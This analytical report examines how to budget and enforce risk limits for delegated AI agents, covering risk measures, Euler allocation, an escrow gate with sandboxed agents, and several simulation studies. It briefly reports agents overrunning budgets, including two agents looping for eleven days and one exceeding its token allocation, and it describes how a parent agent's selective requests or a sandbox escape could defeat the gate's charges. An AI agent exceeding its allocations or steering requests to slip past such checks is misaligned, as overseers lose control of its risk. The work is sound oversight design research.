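In *Delegation Risk*, Gooen compares his research assistant's expected harm with a nuclear safety target. He multiplies a core damage target of one in a million per year by $10 billion of damage, which gives $10,000 a year. With the verifier added, he puts the assistant's expected harm at about $8,000 a year and calls the two roughly comparable. But he gets the $8,000 by multiplying the mistaken monthly total of $671 by twelve. The correct monthly total of $1,671 gives about $20,000 a year, twice the nuclear figure.

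A bigger problem with the nuclear figure is that one in a million was a guideline for a large release of radioactive material, not for a core melt. A large release is rarer because most reactors have a containment building around the core. The Commission only proposed the guideline for further study, and according to the NRC (1998), staff concluded that they could not develop it as proposed. The NRC's 1983 objective for a large-scale core melt was one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times Gooen's number. The 1986 policy omitted that objective, but ten years later the advisers still treated one in 10,000 as the goal for core damage and asked the NRC to make it a fundamental goal.

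If a core melt costs $10 billion, the target allows $1 million of expected harm a year, 50 times the assistant's corrected figure. If instead a large release costs $10 billion, Gooen's figure of $10,000 is right for large releases, but contained melts need their own row. At an assumed $2 billion each, contained melts would add about $200,000 of expected harm a year.

Even with the right numbers, the comparison would not show whether the assistant is safe enough, because the reactor's benefits are so much larger. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth $400 million at five cents each, so $1 million of expected harm is 0.25% of the value of its output. The assistant replaces an analyst who costs $72,000 a year, and its $20,000 of expected harm is 28% of that. The 1983 objectives also left out sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. The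 closest equivalent for the assistant is defection, which makes up more than a quarter of its expected harm.

### From the board to the employees

A large organisation has to divide its risk budget among many people. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade*, Gooen imagines a board that accepts $5 million of expected harm from all delegation in a company. Each level keeps part of its budget for its own decisions and passes the rest down.

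| Level | People | Receives | Keeps | Share kept | Kept per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | $5.0 million | $0.5 million | 10% | $71,000 |
| Chief executive | 1 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | 33% | $1,500,000 |
| Executives | 5 | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | 67% | $400,000 |
| Managers | 20 | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | 40% | $20,000 |
| Employees | 200 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | 100% | $3,000 |

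The amounts kept add up to $5 million, as they should. Gooen's per-person figures are less consistent. He calculates the board's from the amount it keeps but the executives' from the amount they receive, which gives each executive $600,000 even though a third of that goes to managers.

Gooen also concludes that higher levels retain proportionally more, citing the 33% kept by the chief executive and the 40% kept by managers. Those figures show the opposite, since 33% is the smaller share. From the top down, the share kept rises from 10% to 67%, falls to 40%, and ends at 100%, because employees have nobody to delegate to. The amount kept per person does fall from the chief executive downwards, which fits Gooen's explanation that senior people make more consequential decisions.

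In a "tight" version of the cascade, each employee's risk budget falls from $3,000 to $1,000, which Gooen counts as a 67% reduction in risk. But the company's total is still $5 million, because the $400,000 taken from employees moves to the levels above them. The company is safer only if senior people make the same decisions with less expected harm, and in that case the board should lower the total as well.

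Gooen's example of a reason to tighten is a company having three compliance incidents in a year when it expected about two. If incidents are independent and average two a year, three or more will occur by chance in about a third of years.

### Why tail limits don't add

The cascade can divide $5 million by subtraction because expected harms add. The FAIR Institute's *How to Delegate Risk* uses two data centres to show that value-at-risk does not add in this way. The primary centre could lose up to $10 million in a year and the backup up to $5 million, although small losses are much more likely. In a simulation, the primary loses at most $2 million in 90% of years, and the backup at most $1 million. Their combined loss is at most $2.5 million in 90% of years, less than the $3 million sum of the separate figures, because a bad year at one centre is usually an ordinary year at the other.

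A chief information officer with a combined limit of $2.5 million can therefore give the two directors limits that add up to $3 million. If he made their limits add up to $2.5 million, he would force them to remove risk that he could accept. But the extra $500,000 depends on losses at the two centres being independent. If their bad years always coincided, the combined figure would be the full $3 million. Independence is doubtful for a backup centre, because it takes over the work when the primary fails.

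Averages add exactly, but medians, like other percentiles, may not add even approximately, although the FAIR Institute says that both add approximately. If two delegates each have an independent 40% chance of losing $100, the median loss is zero for each of them and $100 for the pair.

The error can therefore also understate the risk. Suppose two delegates each have an independent 4% chance of losing $100 in a year.

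| Measure, per year | Each delegate | Sum of the two | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 5% | $80 | $160 | $103.20 |

Each delegate has a value-at-risk of zero, like the treasurer. The chance that at least one of the two causes a loss is 7.84%, which raises the pair's value-at-risk to $100. A company with 20 such delegates would lose money in 56% of years, even though each delegate's value-at-risk is zero.

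Conditional value-at-risk avoids this problem. In 10,000 years, the pair loses $200 in 16 years and $100 in 768. The worst 500 years are those 16 plus 484 of the $100 years, with an average loss of $103.20. That is less than the $160 total for the two delegates measured separately. With this measure, separate limits that add up to the budget will always keep the pair within it.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made this a formal requirement. They call a measure *coherent* if it has four properties:

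- An arrangement that loses at least as much as another in every case has at least as much risk.
- Adding a dollar of safe reserve lowers the risk by a dollar.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks.

Value-at-risk fails only the last property, *subadditivity*. Conditional value-at-risk and expected harm have all four. The probability of any harm isn't coherent, because doubling every loss leaves it unchanged. But it is subadditive, since the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. A principal can therefore divide a limit on this probability into shares that add up to the limit, and the overall probability will stay within it if each share is respected.

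### Dividing the total by contribution

Equal shares are the simplest way to divide a budget. If the research assistant's three delegates split $2,000 a month equally, each would get $667. The code deployer, with an expected harm of $1,100, would have to stop or change, while the summariser would leave $517 unused, even though the three together were within budget. Shares in proportion to current expected harm would cover all three delegates. But the deployer would get the largest share, $1,243, because its bugs do the most expected harm, and a delegate that improved would get less at the next review.

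Neither equal nor proportional shares account for delegates that fail together. Suppose delegates A, B and C each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. A and B run on the same model and always fail together, while C fails independently. The principal limits the average loss in the worst 1% of years. A and B fail in all of those years, losing $200,000 between them, and C also fails in 1% of them, so the average loss is $201,000. Both rules would assign $67,000 to each delegate, because the three look identical when measured separately.

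*Euler allocation* instead measures how much each delegate adds to the total. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, defines a contribution as the rate at which total risk grows when one unit grows slightly. In symbols, if ρ is the risk measure, L the total loss and Lᵢ the loss from delegate i:

contribution of i = the derivative of ρ(L + hLᵢ) with respect to h, at h = 0

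If A's losses were 10% larger, the total would rise by $10,000, so A's contribution is $100,000. B's is the same. If C's losses were 10% larger, the total would rise by $100, so C's contribution is $1,000. The three contributions add up to the total of $201,000. A theorem of Leonhard Euler guarantees that contributions add up to the total for any smooth measure that doubles when every loss doubles.

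Under conditional value-at-risk, a delegate's contribution is its average loss in the organisation's worst cases. A principal can simulate 10,000 years and average each delegate's losses over the 100 years with the largest total losses. The result can be unreliable when disasters are rare. A delegate with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year would have about ten disasters in the simulation, but the number could easily be seven or thirteen, which would change its share by 30%. Tasche cites research that found such estimates very volatile.

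Measuring each delegate's share as the difference between the total risk with and without that delegate can leave part of the total unassigned. For the two delegates that each have a 4% chance of losing $100, conditional value-at-risk falls from $103.20 to $80 when either one is removed. Each is therefore assigned $23.20, which leaves $56.80, more than half of the total, unassigned. Tasche shows that for smooth, subadditive risk measures that double when losses double, these shares never add up to more than the total.

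His main argument for Euler allocation is that it helps identify better combinations. Suppose A, B and C each bring in $5,000 a year after costs. With equal shares of the risk, all three earn 7.5 cents per dollar of risk. With Euler contributions, A and B earn 5 cents and C earns $5, so the principal should give C more work. Only Euler contributions guarantee that giving more work to a delegate with an above-average return on its contribution improves the overall return.

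However, the guarantee covers only small changes. If the principal tripled C's work and the possible loss tripled too, the worst 1% of years would be those in which C fails. C's contribution would rise from $1,000 to $300,000, while those of A and B would fall to $1,000 each. A manager responsible for A would then be using almost none of their allowance because of a decision about someone else's delegate. Tasche mentions the related criticism that Euler allocation doesn't suit large institutions that manage risk in separate departments, and another paper's conclusion that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all.

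Euler allocation works with several levels of management. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) considers a bank with business units and several types of loss in each. Dividing the total directly among the types of loss gives the same result as dividing it first among the units and then within each unit. In Gooen's cascade, the employees' contributions would add up to their manager's if everyone used the company's worst years rather than their own department's.

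A coherent risk measure also makes the division hard to object to. *Capital allocation and risk appetite under Solvency II framework* (2015) cites a proof that Euler allocation then has "no undercut", meaning that no group of units receives a larger share than the risk it would have on its own. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that some shares can be negative when parts of a portfolio hedge each other. An insurance policy that pays out when A and B fail would have a negative share, leaving more of the budget for other delegates.

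### A common price for risk

A principal can also avoid fixed shares by putting a price on risk and letting each part of the organisation decide how much to use. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang derives such a price from a linear program, a standard method for maximising a total subject to limits. For each type of delegate and each way it could work, let y be the expected number, w the value of the work, r the risk charge and c the computing cost. The principal chooses the numbers to:

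maximise Σ y·w, subject to Σ y·r ≤ risk budget and Σ y·c ≤ computing budget

A further condition requires the number of delegates of each type to equal the number that the principal and the other delegates create. The solution also gives the extra value that one more unit of each budget would bring. Each delegate multiplies the risk and computing an option uses by these marginal values, subtracts the results from the option's value, and picks the option with the highest remainder. An option's value includes the net value of any sub-delegates created under it.

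Suppose a company accepts a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe and can give authority to several payments agents and code agents, none of which pass it on to other agents. The figures are invented, and we assume computing is free.

| Grant of authority | Value | Risk | Value per 0.1 percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payments agent | $400 | 0.25% | $160 |
| First code agent | $600 | 0.50% | $120 |
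| Second payments agent | $200 | 0.25% | $80 |
| Second code agent | $300 | 0.50% | $60 |
| Third payments agent | $75 | 0.25% | $30 |
| Third code agent | $100 | 0.50% | $20 |

At a price of $50 per 0.1 percentage points, the first four grants are worth making. They use exactly 1.5% and bring in $1,500. If the company instead gave each team half the budget, the payments team would use its 0.75% on three agents and the code team would have room for only one, for a total of $1,275. The price depends on the size of the budget. With a budget of 1%, only the top three grants fit, and the price has to be between $60 and $80.

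This simple rule works only if each extra grant brings less value per unit of risk than the one before. If a code agent is useless without a second one to check its work, a team that considers one grant at a time will never make the first grant. Like Wang's limit on the authority reproduction rate, the linear program controls only average risk, so each task still needs its own limit.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, the principal had to supply the weight on risk, but here the budget determines it. Nuclear regulators have also worked in the other direction, setting prices directly. According to the NRC's history, the advisers' 1980 proposal would have made plants pay for improvements costing up to $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

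### Splitting a tail probability among agents

Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, divide a budget automatically while choosing which agents should do a job. In their example, a drone can reach its target through either of two rooms, and a separately trained agent flies each leg. The loss on a leg is higher the closer the drone comes to an obstacle. The loss for the whole route is the largest loss on any leg, because a clear room doesn't make a near miss in another room any safer. They look for the route with the lowest value-at-risk. If the allowed risk is 10%, for example, a route's value-at-risk is the smallest loss that the drone exceeds on at most 10% of journeys.

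The algorithm splits the 10% among the agents on a route. If one agent exceeds its own loss limit 4% of the time and the other 6%, the chance that either does is at most 10%, whether or not their failures are related. The larger of the two limits is therefore a safe estimate for the route.

The split matters because agents differ. Suppose a clumsy agent and a careful agent each get 5%. The clumsy agent's loss limit is 8 and the careful agent's is 3, so the estimate for the route is 8. Giving the clumsy agent 9% and the careful agent 1% might lower the clumsy agent's limit to 6 and raise the careful agent's to 5, which would reduce the estimate for the route to 6.

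Trying every split on every route would take too long, so Shabadi and Alur cut the budget into small equal units, such as 100 units of 0.1%, and work forward from the start. At each point they record the best way to get there for every amount of budget used, and they use those records to work out the next step. The running time grows with the square of the number of points in the network, whereas the number of routes can grow exponentially.

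They tested the algorithm on simulated tasks with agents trained by trial and error, including navigating through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and carrying boxes on limited battery power. It always found the same route as an exhaustive search, and its risk estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended level. On a route with eight agents, it divided the 10% as follows:

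| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Equal shares would have been 1.25% each. The second agent needed no allowance because even its worst loss in the samples was below the limit for the route. The algorithm has to divide the budget into fairly small units to find a split like this. With only five units for eight agents, at least three get nothing, and the estimates for this route were poor. With 100 units, the estimates stayed accurate on simulated routes of up to 40 agents.

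Shabadi and Alur prove that, with independent losses and enough samples, splitting the budget makes the estimate only slightly worse. For a 10% budget, the estimate is at most the loss that the best route exceeds 9.5% of the time. A second theorem, for limited samples, is much weaker. With 10,000 samples, 100 units and nine points in the network (the minimum for eight agents in a row), it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the drone's loss exceeds the estimate on at most about 36% of journeys. Lowering that limit to 11% would take about 7 million samples. The experimental results were far better than the theorem guarantees, but a principal who needs a guarantee can't rely on them.

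Correlated losses can make this method too cautious, unlike the cases in which delegates fail together and the losses add up. In a test with artificial losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but greatly overstated the risk when the losses were perfectly correlated. If eight identical agents each have 1.25% of the budget and always exceed their limits together, the route exceeds its limit 1.25% of the time instead of 10%. The principal leaves most of the budget unused and may reject a good route, but doesn't take on more risk than intended.

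The method is safe in this way because it limits the largest single loss, not the total. That makes sense for a drone, or for privacy rules that one serious violation would break. It can be badly wrong for money, because if ten agents each lose $1 million on the same day, the largest loss is $1 million but the company has lost $10 million. None of the experiments used language models, and Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that losses for language-model agents may be hard to define and expensive to measure.

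Splitting the probability in the same way can also limit the total loss if the principal adds the agents' loss limits instead of taking the largest. With shares of 4% and 6%, the total loss can exceed the sum of the two limits at most 10% of the time, because at least one agent would have to exceed its own limit. This also corrects the misleading zeros for the two delegates who each have a 4% chance of losing $100. Each was measured against the full 5%. If they share it, one can take 4% and keep a limit of zero, but the other has only 1% left, so its limit is $100. The two limits add up to $100, which is the pair's actual value-at-risk.

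## Keeping to the budget while delegates act

A principal can divide a risk budget in advance only if it knows who the delegates will be. Suppose a company accepts a 2% chance of a catastrophe on one task and gives each of four agents a share of 0.5%. If one of them then starts ten more agents, no budget is left for them. Giving each new agent 0.5% would raise the total to 7%. Reserving a share for every agent that might appear would leave most of the budget unused, because many agents only read, draft or test and never do anything that could cause the catastrophe.

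Limits on individual agents don't ensure that their combined risk stays within the budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable spending a day. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert prompts them all to buy at once, every order is within its limit, but the company's exposure is 2.4 times what it can tolerate. With a thousand agents, it is 48 times.

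AI agents often overrun their computing budgets, even though computing use is much easier to measure than risk. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed reports of such overruns. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and their owners found out from a $47,000 bill.

### Charging at activation

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang proposes a procedure called Progressive Risk Vesting, which charges for the power to do harm instead of for the creation of an agent. The principal chooses a limit δ on the probability of a specified catastrophe and puts it in an *escrow*, a shared account that the agents cannot alter. The procedure then works as follows:

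1. Every new agent starts in a *sandbox*, where external controls make the catastrophe impossible. There it can reason, run tests and create more sandboxed agents without using any of the risk budget.
2. An agent that needs to do something that could cause the catastrophe sends a request to a gate outside the agents' control. The gate records who is asking and exactly what for, so that nobody can change the request later.
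3. The gate applies fixed rules about permissions and destinations. If a request breaks one, the gate denies it or asks a human to narrow it.
4. For any other request, the gate sets a charge, which is an upper limit on the probability that the action causes the catastrophe.
5. If the escrow holds enough, the gate deducts the charge and grants the authority in a single step, so two requests cannot spend the same balance. Otherwise it refuses or asks for a narrower request.

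A coding agent can therefore edit and test an isolated copy of a program, and a banking agent can draft a transfer, without using any of the risk budget. Deploying the program or sending the transfer does draw on the budget. Human approval doesn't bypass the escrow, because the approved request goes back through the gate and draws on the budget like any other.

A request cancelled before the agent receives its authority uses none of the budget. Once the agent has that authority, the charge is permanent, even if the action turns out to be harmless, and a retry needs a new charge. Refunding harmless actions would let agents exceed the risk limit. If each action had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the gate returned the charge whenever nothing went wrong, agents could take a thousand actions, with a 99% chance of at least one catastrophe, while the escrow still looked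 full.

An agent can pass parts of its balance to sub-agents, provided that what it spends and what it passes on add up to no more than what it received. With 2%, it could spend 0.5% itself and give three sub-agents 0.5% each, but it could not give each of them the full 2%. *Token Budgets* tests a way to enforce a similar rule for computing budgets. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject code that spends the same budget twice.

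### Why the total stays within the limit

Number the activations in the order in which the gate approves them. Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes the catastrophe, and let aᵢ be its charge. The procedure has two requirements:

P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ, however the task unfolds

The proof starts with the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Next, each P(Hᵢ) equals the average of its conditional probability over all the ways the task could have gone before that approval. By the first requirement, this is at most the average of aᵢ. The charges add up to no more than δ in every case, so their average total can't exceed δ either:

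P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) = Σ E[P(Hᵢ | history)] ≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ δ

If a task has only three activations, the later charges are zero, so nobody needs to know in advance how many agents there will be.

The proof does not assume that agents fail independently. If two agents share a defect, their failures overlap, and the union bound counts the overlap twice, which only makes the limit more cautious. The result also holds for trees that would otherwise grow forever. With an authority reproduction rate of 1.4, an unlimited tree had more than a 50% chance of catastrophe. With an escrow of 2% and a charge of 0.5% per activation, the gate approves at most four activations, and the risk stays within 2%.

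The drawback is that the gate blocks the fifth request, however useful it is. An agent that has moved half a database and can't get approval to move the rest may leave the company worse off than if it had never started. The company can avoid this by charging the whole move to the budget at the outset. Wang allows a single charge for a longer grant of authority if the charge covers every use of that authority and all the effects.

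### How selection makes charges too low

The proof depends on each charge being valid given everything that led to the request, including why the parent agent chose this sub-agent over the others. A charge that is right for the average candidate can be much too low for those that reach the gate.

In Wang's example, half of the candidates carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that can't distinguish the two groups assigns every candidate a risk of r. The monitor is *calibrated*, meaning that harm would occur as often as predicted if every candidate received authority. But if the parent can distinguish the groups and requests authority only for the risky candidates, every activation has a true risk of 2r. With r at 0.5%, a 2% budget allows four activations, whose combined risk could be as high as 4%.

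Even a parent with no malicious intent might request live access only for the hardest jobs, because it can finish the easy ones in the sandbox, and agents are more likely to fail at hard jobs. A chain of delegates can repeat this filtering at every level. Suppose one candidate in eight carries a risk of 8r and the rest carry none, so the average is r. If each of three levels discards half of the candidates it receives, and every discarded candidate is harmless, only risky candidates remain, and the true risk is eight times the charge. Filtering out the risky candidates instead would make the charges too high, which wastes some of the budget but is safe.

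Choosing delegates by their test results can also lead a company to underestimate their risk. Suppose ten coding agents each ship a bug in 5% of deployments, and a company tests each of them on twenty deployments. Each agent has a 36% chance of a clean record, so at least one agent will almost certainly finish without a bug. The company may then pick that agent and set aside too little of its risk budget for it, even though the tests were fair and the agent is no better than the rest.

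Statisticians have studied this kind of error for decades. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes Benjamini and Yekutieli's finding that confidence intervals for selected quantities contain the true value less often than they should. Their correction for independent estimates widens the intervals when a smaller share is selected. To keep the expected share of wrong intervals at 5% after picking one agent out of ten, the company would use a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one. For an agent with no bugs in twenty tests, this raises the upper limit on its bug rate from about 14% to 23%. The correction controls the average share of errors among selected agents, but Wang's proof requires a stronger guarantee that holds for every request.

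### Creation or activation

Wang ran a simulation to compare charging at activation with charging at creation. In each task, a parent creates some sandboxed candidates, sees a noisy quality score for each, and gives authority to the highest scorer. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, the computing penalty is 0.004 per candidate, the risk budget is 5%, and the charge is 1%.

| | Charge at creation | Charge at activation |
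|---|---|---|
| Candidates the budget allows | 5 | No limit |
| Best number of candidates | 5 | 14 |
| Risk budget used | 5% | 1% |
| Mean utility | 0.6971 | 0.7372 |

Charging the budget when a candidate is activated, rather than when it is created, raises average utility by 5.75%. Utility is the quality of the chosen candidate minus a penalty for computing, averaged over 100,000 tasks that Wang did not use to find the best number of candidates. Both rules allow the same amount of actual risk because only one candidate receives authority, but charging at creation uses four-fifths of the budget on candidates that never act.

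The simulation uses random numbers as candidates instead of AI agents, and the size of the gain depends on the settings. There would be no gain if computing cost so much that the best number of candidates was five or fewer. The direction of the effect is more general. Activated agents are always a subset of created ones, so with the same charge per agent, any plan that fits the budget under charging at creation also fits under charging at activation.

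However, counting an agent's risk against the budget at activation relies more on the sandbox. If each sandboxed agent had a 0.1% chance of escaping and causing the catastrophe, fourteen candidates would add 1.4 percentage points of uncounted risk, compared with 0.5 points for five.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a compromise in which the system reserves a charge while an agent prepares its action, then confirms or cancels the charge. Refunds for cancelled candidates would let Wang's parent examine more than five candidates in several batches. The design also refunds the charge after an agent successfully undoes an action. This makes sense for a limit on exposure at any one moment, but not for a limit on total expected harm over a period, because the agent might have failed to undo the action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler have not yet tested refunds.

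### From probability to money

The same argument works for expected harm. Suppose that before each approval, the principal can put an upper bound Dᵢ on the damage, perhaps through a damage cap, and a valid upper bound pᵢ on the probability. The expected loss from that activation, given everything known at the time, is at most pᵢDᵢ. If the gate deducts this amount from a budget of B dollars and never overdraws it, then:

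E[total loss] ≤ E[Σ pᵢDᵢ] ≤ B

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, prove a version of this for AI agents that use tools. For example, an agent with a 0.5% chance of misusing a payment card with a $10,000 limit would use $50 of the budget. Lowering the card's limit to $2,000 would reduce that to $10.

The bound on damage has to hold in the circumstances of the request. An average from past months isn't enough, because bugs may be both more likely and more expensive in busy months. The bound must also include any extra damage from losses that make each other worse. In the earlier example of two copies of the customer records, each with a 1% chance of loss, the charge for work on the first copy can be $1. If nobody knows how closely the two failures are related, the charge for work on the second has to be about $5,000, because the failures might always happen together, which would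 mean a 1% chance of losing $500,000.

A ceiling on expected harm also limits the chance of a large loss, though only loosely. If expected harm is at most B dollars, then by Markov's inequality the probability of losing at least x dollars is at most B/x. A monthly budget of $2,000 therefore allows at most a 0.2% chance of losing $1 million or more in a month. A principal who wants a lower chance needs a separate escrow for large losses.

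### Ledgers in simulation

Zhang and colleagues found in a simulation that keeping a running total of expected harm made outcomes worse. Each simulated task has twenty actions, with damage on a scale from 0 to 1. For each action, a controller decides whether to run it directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a human. The basic controller picks the option with the lowest combined burden of expected harm and checking. A second version also limits the expected harm from directly run actions to 0.08 per task.

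With the same amount of computing used for checks, the limit raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful action from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once the budget ran out, the controller had to check even low-risk actions late in the task. The share of actions that went to a human fell from 8.7% to 4.3%, so dangerous actions probably got less attention. A ledger limits total risk but doesn't show which actions most need a check. A penalty on risk, applied from the start of the task, would ration the budget better than using it on whichever actions come first.

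With the ledger, harm from directly run actions also exceeded the budget, by 2%, or by 10% when the budget was 0.04. Each action's charge was a calibrated estimate of probability multiplied by estimated damage. The charge was too low for 54% of these actions, but the proof requires it to be high enough for every one. The ledger also omitted harm from actions that were checked first, which made up about half of all harm. A gate should charge those actions for the risk that remains after checking.

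In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's experiment with purchasing agents, a ledger kept the company within its tolerance in all 300 runs, whereas individual limits failed in every run. With a circuit breaker that stopped the agents when observed losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if information was instant and 2.2 times if it was delayed by fifty time steps.

The ledger charged 52% of each order's value, an amount the unrecoverable loss exceeds only 5% of the time. The average loss was 25%, so the charges included a wide margin. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then tested what happens when the charges are wrong.

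| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges half as large | 32% of runs exceed the tolerance |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the buying rush | 59% of runs exceed it |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after five time steps | 39% of runs exceed it |
| Charges four times as large | Agents can make only 5% of purchases by value |

The fall in recovery is another failure to condition on history. The price alert that makes agents buy can also change how much they could lose, so a charge based on ordinary days no longer applies. The rush lasted fifty time steps, but correcting the charges after ten was no better than leaving them alone, because most of the damage had already been done.

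A 95th-percentile charge would also be a poor choice for rare disasters. Like any value-at-risk at 5%, it would be zero for the treasurer, whereas a charge for expected harm would not.

A shared ledger can also block harmless work. After the buying rush used up the budget, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. In a separate test with one rogue group of agents, an unaffected group completed only 48% of its work when both drew on the same budget. Capping the rogue group at 60% of the total, while keeping the overall limit, raised this to 89%.

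### Other ways to limit delegates

Four other designs also adjust what delegates may do during a task, but they limit different things.

| Design | What it limits | Response when risk or use gets too high |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | Six totals, including irreversible effects and a damage score | Refuse the action |
| *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* | Probability that a single decision breaks a safety rule | Give the sub-agent less authority |
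| *Agent Contracts* | Computing, tool calls, time and money | Stop the agent |
| Yan and colleagues' takeover model | Nothing, since risk is a cost to weigh against others | Make a human takeover more likely |

The damage score in *Bounded Agents* runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many people or systems a resource affects, how hard the effect is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. By default, each sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, and whatever the agents above it have already used counts against that ceiling. If the first agent has a ceiling of 2, its sub-agent gets 1.4 and the next one 0.98. A production database scores 0.88, so the third agent could change it only if the agents above had used no more than 0.1 in total.

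*Bounded Agents* proves that an agent can never reach more than its parent, but the proof covers only a single chain of delegation, so sub-agents working in parallel still need a shared budget. Adding up scores is also a poor measure of total damage, because a calendar entry scores 0.14 and six of them use almost as much of the ceiling as a production database. In 99 scripted chains of two to eight hops, the software allowed or refused every action as intended, which shows that it follows its rules but not that the rules keep losses low.

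*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* gives each sub-agent a degree of authority between 0, where it only makes recommendations, and 1, where it acts alone. A neural network learns how much weight to put on safety in each situation. A planned medical test would cap this degree at 0.7 for very ill patients. Each decision must be safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

That limit applies to each decision separately. With δ at 5%, the chance that at least one of twenty independent decisions is unsafe could be 64%. To keep the whole task within 5%, the principal would have to limit each decision to 0.25%, or use an escrow. The design's main theorem, that more weight on safety produces safer delegation, also rests on an assumption nearly the same as its conclusion. The paper has no experimental results yet, only a detailed plan for tests on hospital, stock market and education data.

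Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* limits the resources agents can use. A coordinator divides its budget among sub-agents, keeps a reserve of typically 10–15%, and returns anything they don't use to a shared pool. The sub-agents' total allocation can't exceed the coordinator's budget. This resembles the rule for passing on an escrow balance, but unused computing can be used later, whereas a risk that an agent has already taken can't be recovered.

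In a test on 70 coding problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without contracts, but the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. The contract allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and included reminders of the remaining budget. Agents without contracts averaged about 35,000 tokens, well below the contract's ceiling of 50,000, so the ceiling alone can't explain most of the saving.

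Ye and Tan also ran 50 research tasks with three agents each, and the allocations always stayed within the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against an allocation of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the system counts a call's tokens only after the call ends. Such an overrun costs a little money. Stopping an agent after an irreversible action would be too late, so an escrow has to deduct the charge before the agent acts.

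Yan and colleagues, whose incident data showed that errors tend to cluster, also modelled when a human should take control from an AI agent. In their model, an incident's effect on later ones fades with time, and the human can weaken that effect by spending effort on checking while in control. A learning program chooses how much checking to do and how urgently to switch control, using a score that combines project quality, operating costs, handoff costs and risk.

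In simulated projects, this program scored 4.5 points higher than an AI agent in permanent control and 1.4 points higher than a human in permanent control, with scores of roughly −94 to −98. It came within half a point of an approximately optimal policy that had access to the true incident rates. A project that started under AI control spent more of its time under human control when incidents had more influence on later ones: 0.9% at half the normal influence, 46.4% at normal influence, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal.

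Because risk is only one of the costs in the score, the program accepts more risk when human control costs more. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%, and incidents increased. A principal with a fixed risk budget would instead have to give the agent less work or pay for human control. The score also treats sudden improvements in quality as risk, since it penalises large changes in either direction.

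The model doesn't guarantee a prompt takeover, because the program sets the rate of handoffs but not their exact timing. At a rate of two per hour, the average wait is half an hour, and there is a 37% chance that the human still hasn't taken over by then. Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

An escrow could use the same incident history to set how much risk to deduct for each deployment. If an error triples the risk of the next deployment from 0.5% to 1.5%, a remaining balance of 1.5% covers one more deployment instead of three. The gate could also delay further deployments until the effect of the error has faded.

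## Estimating the probabilities and the damages

A gate can deduct the right amount only if someone has estimated how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do. For instance, no test or record supports the estimate of a 0.0001 monthly chance that Gooen's research assistant deploys malicious code. The Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections* lists four sources for a probability: records of similar systems, adversarial tests, expert judgement, and "conservative defaults" of 0.1 for the output of a language model and 0.01 for ordinary code.

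### What a default of 0.1 does to the total

The default is the cheapest of the four. Here is the research assistant again, with 0.1 in every row.

| Harm mode | Damage | Gooen's expected harm | Expected harm at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents a paper | $5,000 | $100 | $500 |
| Leaks proprietary data | $50,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Deploys buggy code | $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Deploys malicious code | $1,000,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
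| Misroutes a task | $2,000 | $20 | $200 |
| Grants excessive permissions | $100,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $1,770 | $117,700 |

The new total is almost 59 times the $2,000 budget, so the principal would have to reject the assistant. The ranking of harm modes also changes, because with the same probability in every row it depends only on damage. Buggy code falls from 56% of the total to less than 2%, and malicious code rises to 85%.

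The FAQ also doesn't specify whether 0.1 applies to a month or to a single output. If it applies to each of twenty monthly deployments, the assistant causes on average two breaches a month, each doing a million dollars of damage. The default makes more sense as the chance that an output is wrong in some way. Twenty deployments would then include about two faulty ones a month, and Gooen's 5% monthly chance of a damaging bug would mean that about one faulty deployment in forty causes an outage. The principal still needs a separate estimate of how often a faulty deployment causes an outage.

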